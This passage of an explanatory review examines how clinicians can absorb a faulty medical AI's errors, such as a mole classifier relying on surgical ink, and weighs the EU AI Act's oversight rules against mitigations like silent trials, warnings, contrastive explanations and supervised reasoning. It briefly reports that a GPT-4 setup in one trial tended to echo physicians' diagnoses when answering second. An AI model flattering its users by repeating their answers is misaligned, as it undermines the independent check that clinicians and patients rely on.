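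Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A skin model that a private clinic buys in 2027 might therefore never come under Article 14. A separate proposal from December 2025 could also largely exempt medical devices. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the Act's high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly.

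Guidance elsewhere is no more specific. Amoei and colleagues cite 2024 guidance from the World Health Organization and January 2025 draft guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices in the United States. They conclude that such guidance regularly asks for people to oversee clinical AI, but seldom explains at what point they should step in or how a hospital could check that their oversight is effective. They add that neither document gives hospitals a way to measure how much their doctors' errors overlap with a model's.

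Article 14 of the AI Act probably does not cover a bias the reviewer has already learned. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that the duty is to make reviewers aware of it, not to reduce it. Article 14 defines this bias as reliance on a system's output. A doctor who has adopted a model's cut-off and applies it with the model off is not relying on any output. She could know that people tend to trust machines too much without realizing that her own idea of a suspicious mole had shifted.

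Article 14 can be read more broadly, because it also requires oversight to be effective. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that effectiveness should be the legal standard, so that a provider could not meet its duty just by issuing a notice about automation bias. On that reading, a reviewer who misses a third of the model's mistakes because she has learned to make them herself is not providing effective oversight. One could also argue that the hospital has failed to assign someone competent. But Vicente and Matute point out that current laws do not define adequate supervision, and Article 14 does not explicitly require anyone to test reviewers without the model.

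Since July 2026, the Act has required organisations to support their staff's understanding of AI, but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Training does not guarantee good review either. Amoei and colleagues report that physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI lost 14 to 18 percentage points of accuracy when a language model gave them wrong recommendations.

The Act requires at least two people to confirm a result from remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, with some exceptions for police and border control. It has no similar rule for medical diagnosis. Such a rule would add less protection if both people had learned from the same model.

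A learned bias would also be hard to prove after a patient came to harm. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that a single decision rarely demonstrates automation bias, and that the correct answer is often uncertain. They suggest that experts could examine a system's usage records, including time stamps that might reveal that a reviewer was not paying attention. In a case of bias inheritance, however, those records could show that the doctor took her time and wrote down her own diagnosis before finding that the model agreed.

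## Ways to keep people from learning the model's errors

Since the law barely addresses learned bias, protection depends mostly on how hospitals and medical schools use their models. They can change the pictures, hide or delay the model's answers, change what they tell people about the model, or give learners a better source of correct answers. Researchers have usually judged such measures by the decisions people make while they can see the AI's advice, which tests for automation bias. Only a few have then tested people with the AI off, and none appears to have used an irrelevant cue such as ink.

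### Changing the pictures

When Winkler and colleagues cropped the ink out of their photographs, the network raised far fewer false alarms, so it had less of a shortcut to pass on. But cropping can't remove ink that touches the mole, and it also removes useful surroundings, such as the sun-damaged skin that helped the students in Vienna recognise actinic keratoses. And if a student trains only on cropped pictures, she can't learn from them whether ink predicts melanoma, so she will bring whatever she already believes about marked moles to the clinic.

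Showing a learner the same mole with and without ink keeps her from learning to rely on the ink, as long as each picture comes with the correct diagnosis. Both pictures in a pair have the same diagnosis, so the ink can't help her predict it. If the faulty model supplies the diagnoses instead, she can learn its shortcut especially easily from the same pairs, because the diagnosis changes when only the ink is different.

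Training on paired pictures made one small model much less likely to report lesions that researchers had erased. No published study appears to have tested whether such pairs protect people from learning a model's errors, either while they use the AI or when they work without it.

### Hiding the answers

One way to keep clinicians from learning a model's errors is to hide its answers from them in a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes one in Toronto, where clinicians treated infants with hydronephrosis as usual from August to December 2020 while a separate team recorded the model's predictions from the same ultrasounds. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed, although 387 were not. A clinician who had taken those answers as correct could have learned to suspect obstruction in every kidney.

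Much of the problem was the file format. Giving the model each patient's age and which side the kidney was on raised the area under the curve only from 0.50 to 0.51. Saving the new images in the same format as the training images raised it to 0.84 without that extra information. Even then, the model wrongly flagged about three-quarters of the unobstructed kidneys, so it needed more work before anyone could safely learn from it.

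A silent trial reveals a shortcut only if the pattern the model learned doesn't hold for the new patients. If the clinic marks moles the same way they were marked in the archive, relying on ink will improve the model's score in the trial too. The researchers would have to photograph some moles both with and without ink to find the fault.

The Toronto team did not test whether hiding the model's answers changed clinicians' later decisions. The protection also ends when the hospital starts using the model. But a silent trial gives the hospital clinicians' diagnoses and the model's answers for the same patients, recorded before either could influence the other. The hospital could use these records to count the cases that both got wrong.

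### Deciding before seeing the answer

A less drastic option is to have the doctor record her own diagnosis before she sees the model's. Columbia University reports that in the study by Xu and colleagues, lay people and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first. Physicians deferred especially strongly when the recommendation came with a language model's explanation.

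People who decide before seeing the AI's answer may be somewhat less accurate if the AI is good. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) gave 70 physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its diagnoses with theirs. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered before seeing the AI's analysis and 85% when they answered after it. The difference between 82% and 85% could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps alone, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who answered first, with a confidence interval of 1.1 to 16 points.

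The AI working alone scored highest, so deferring to it was usually right. The other order might have done better with an AI that often made the same mistake.

The trial also had practical difficulties. Physicians who decided first took about a minute longer per case, although this too could be chance. Six of the 43 departed from the procedure on at least one case, and some of them gave the AI the case without including their own answer. This also seems to be the trial in which the AI tended to repeat the physician's diagnoses when it answered second. Keeping the physician's answer from the AI until both had finished would prevent this.

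These results concern immediate decisions, and the evidence on later ones is less encouraging. In Glickman and Sharot's experiments, people always gave their own answer before seeing the network's, but those answers still drifted towards its bias. In Vicente and Matute's 2023 experiments, practising unaided beforehand did not stop people from following the AI.

Deciding before seeing the model's answer may even make some errors easier to learn. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, people learn from surprise, and a student who has called an inked mole harmless will notice when the model labels it melanoma. If she trusts the model more than herself, she may treat the disagreement as a correction.

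### Warning people

A warning is meant to change how people treat the AI's answers while leaving those answers in view. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*. They reused their tissue-sample task, with an AI that misclassified every sample with one particular proportion (10 of the 60 samples). Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often people misclassified the affected kind of sample.

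| Experiment | What people heard about the AI | AI on | AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 15–19% | 13–14% |
| 2 | No warning | 24–35% | 24–31% |
| 3 | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 32% | 15% |
| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
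| 3 | Same warning, but never used the AI | 4% | 6% |

Experiment 1 divided 175 university students into three groups. One was told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another was given the same information in different words, and the third was told nothing about accuracy. The students told that 20% were wrong made fewer errors than the uninformed students, but the difference was significant only in the second half of the phase with the AI, when the uninformed students had begun to follow it more. Without the AI, the groups did not differ significantly.

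Knowing how often an AI fails does not seem to be enough to keep people from copying its errors. The uninformed students estimated its error rate most accurately (22%, when the true figure was 17%), yet they copied the most errors.

Experiment 2 tested a general warning on 198 people recruited online. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error, and half also read that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The AI's errors were false alarms for some people and missed cases of the disease for others, so the table gives ranges. The type of error made no significant difference. Warned people made roughly half as many of the AI's errors as unwarned people, both with the AI on and with it off.

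The same warning had less effect in Experiment 3, which had 243 participants. It made almost no difference while the AI was on, when warned and unwarned people both made far more errors than people who never used the AI. With the AI off, only the unwarned people still made significantly more errors than those who had never used it.

Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced bias inheritance, but the warned group's rate of 15% did not differ significantly from the unwarned group's 24%, so this experiment alone does not establish the effect. The warned group's rate was still more than twice that of people who had never used the AI.

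The three experiments are more convincing together than separately. With the AI off, error rates were about 12, 14 and 9 percentage points lower among people who had been warned about errors than among people who had not. Roughly pooled, the reduction is about 12 points, with a margin of error of about 5. In Experiment 3, the only one with a group that never used the AI, the warning seems to have removed about half of the inherited errors.

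The messages in Experiments 1 and 2 did not measurably change how people classified new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells. In Experiment 2, warned people classified 59% of these samples in the direction of the AI's error, compared with 66% for unwarned people. In Experiment 1, the figures ranged from 45% to 54%, so there was little bias to reduce. A warning may therefore help people reject an AI's clear mistakes but do little to reduce the AI's influence on ambiguous cases.

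All the unaided tests came straight after the phase with the AI, so it is unclear how long the protection lasts. Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, offers a reason to expect that warnings wear off while people are still using an AI. In this theory, people check an AI's answers more when they think it is fallible, and each check strengthens their ability to judge alone. They combine what they have heard about the AI with what they have seen:

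perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + answers seen to be right) / (κ + answers seen)

κ is the number of observed answers that would carry as much weight as the original statement. Suppose a student hears that a model is right 80% of the time, and gives that statement as much weight as 20 answers (κ = 20). If she then sees 60 answers and 50 are right, her estimate is 82.5%. If she sees 1,000 answers and 980 are right, it rises to about 98%. A warning would therefore lose most of its effect if the model was usually right, even if all its errors affected the same kind of mole.

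Trattner tested the theory only in simulations. The theory also assumes that after every case people get a correct explanation from a source other than the AI, which Vicente and Matute's participants did not get.

### Training people about AI

Planted errors misled the 44 physicians even though all of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI, which can tell doctors much more than a one-sentence warning. Beger reports in *The Question Your Validation Can't Answer* that the trial appeared in *NEJM AI* in May 2026 and that physicians scored 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with advice containing planted errors. For the leading diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. These gaps are somewhat smaller than the 14 to 18 points that Amoei and colleagues report, presumably because they adjusted theirs for other differences between the groups.

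NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, so the planted errors probably had a larger effect on the physicians who read them than the averages suggest. The trial had no untrained group, so it does not show whether physicians without the course would have done worse. It also measured only decisions made while the advice was available.

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise for second-year medical students that combined a lecture on AI's limitations with practice using a chatbot. According to the paper, research on automation bias at this stage of training is still limited.

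### Explaining a likely mistake

Explanations that address people's likely mistakes can improve the decisions they make without AI. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), people chose the best of seven exercises for fictional characters, including a retired 62-year-old woman who wanted to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI chose pilates for her, and an ordinary explanation listed the reasons. A contrastive explanation first mentioned that many people would choose resistance training, then explained that pilates does more for flexibility.

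The researchers trained a model on choices that other people had made without AI and used it to predict the likely wrong answer. They then compared that answer with the AI's choice and had GPT-4 explain the difference in plain language.

The 628 people in the analysis each made five decisions alone, then 14 with or without AI, then five more alone. The table shows how well they did on the last five, adjusted for how well they did on the first five.

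| Support in the middle phase | Correct when working alone afterwards |
|---|---|
| No AI | 32% |
| AI's choice with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a random alternative | 41% |
| Person decides first, then sees a contrast with their own choice | 43% |
| AI's choice contrasted with a likely mistake | 47% |

People learned significantly more when the AI contrasted its choice with a likely mistake than when it gave an ordinary explanation. When people decided first, the AI could respond to their actual choice, but they did not learn significantly more than with ordinary explanations. They also felt less competent and less free to choose than when they saw the contrast before deciding. That could make deciding first harder to introduce, although how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned.

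Contrastive explanations did not help people resist the AI's mistakes while they were using it. People who saw these explanations followed 58% of its wrong recommendations, the same share as people who saw ordinary explanations. The results from when people worked without the AI don't show whether they went on to repeat those mistakes. The researchers had the AI make mistakes that lay people would probably have made anyway, so a participant could have improved overall while becoming more attached to some of her own misconceptions.

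A contrastive explanation is only as good as the model behind it. If the model is accurate, the student could read that many people suspect an inked mole because of the ink, but that this mole's border and colour are normal. If the model is faulty and relies on the ink, she could read that many people overlook the ink. She might then learn the shortcut faster than she would from the verdict alone.

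### A better source of correct answers

Students who learn from biopsy results or expert diagnoses instead of the model's answers are not taught the model's errors. The trial of the Danish app showed that practice with such answers can improve doctors' unaided diagnoses. But the trial did not include a faulty AI, so it does not show whether good feedback can prevent or correct bias inheritance.

Good feedback also depends on which cases are chosen, since even accurate biopsy results can reinforce the ink shortcut if doctors biopsy more of the inked moles. A teacher could avoid this by choosing archived moles with reliable diagnoses so that melanoma is equally common with and without ink. This takes experts' time, and reliable diagnoses are harder to get for harmless moles because doctors have little reason to biopsy a mole that doesn't worry anyone.

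The kind of question students answer may also affect whether they learn the shortcut. Trattner proposes tasks that people can't complete by copying an AI's answer, such as identifying which change to the evidence would change the correct answer. For a mole, a teacher could ask whether the diagnosis would change if someone wiped off the ink, or if the border were smoother. The student would have to think about what each feature means, and the correct answer about the ink would contradict the shortcut. Nobody appears to have tested this with medical images.

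DEFT-AI, a method that Abdulnour and colleagues proposed in their 2025 review, gives supervisors a way to ask such questions during ordinary clinical work. The letters stand for diagnosis, evidence, feedback, teaching and a recommendation about using AI. Hill, in *Teaching Medicine in the Age of AI*, describes the steps:

1. The supervisor asks for the student's own reasoning and what she asked the AI, to separate her thinking from its output.
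2. The student gives evidence for and against the diagnosis. The supervisor asks whether she read the AI's sources or did any research of her own.
3. They discuss where her reasoning differed from the AI's and which was right.
4. The supervisor teaches a point about clinical reasoning and about AI.
5. The supervisor advises her on using AI safely.

The second step is the most likely to reveal a student who relies on ink, because she would have to name a feature of the mole that suggests melanoma. The step could fail if she has learned to find inked moles suspicious without knowing why, or if the supervisor learned from the same model and shares her suspicion.

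UCSF's *Diagnosis, Evidence, Feedback and Teaching (DEFT) AI* presents the method as a way to prevent deskilling, which is a different problem from learning a model's errors. According to Medical Brief, the review behind it drew on more than 70 earlier publications. That gives the method a reasonable basis in theory, but apparently no trial has tested whether students supervised this way make better decisions, with or without AI.

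### What protection can cost

Withholding a good model's advice deprives people of its benefits. In the exercise experiment, AI raised accuracy from 31% to 56% on average, even though it lowered accuracy from 29% to 14% on the questions the AI got wrong. Novices who trained with AI on lung scans also made better diagnoses later without it, so hiding the AI can mean people learn less.

In MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Orson Xu, who led the dermatology experiments, says that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones it most easily misleads. A medical school that kept AI from beginners would protect them from its errors but deny help to those who need it most.

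Warnings can reduce accuracy if they make people reject good advice. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with a warning about bias. Such a loss of accuracy would have been hard to detect in Vicente and Matute's own experiments, because people classified most of the other samples almost perfectly without help.

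In harder tasks, warnings could do considerable harm by making people reject correct answers. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 1,000 moles and a student follows it every time. A warning that helps her catch 10 of those errors but also makes her reject the correct answer on 10 of the other 980 moles, or about 1%, would not reduce her total errors for these patients. It could still be worth giving if it kept her from repeating the model's errors later.
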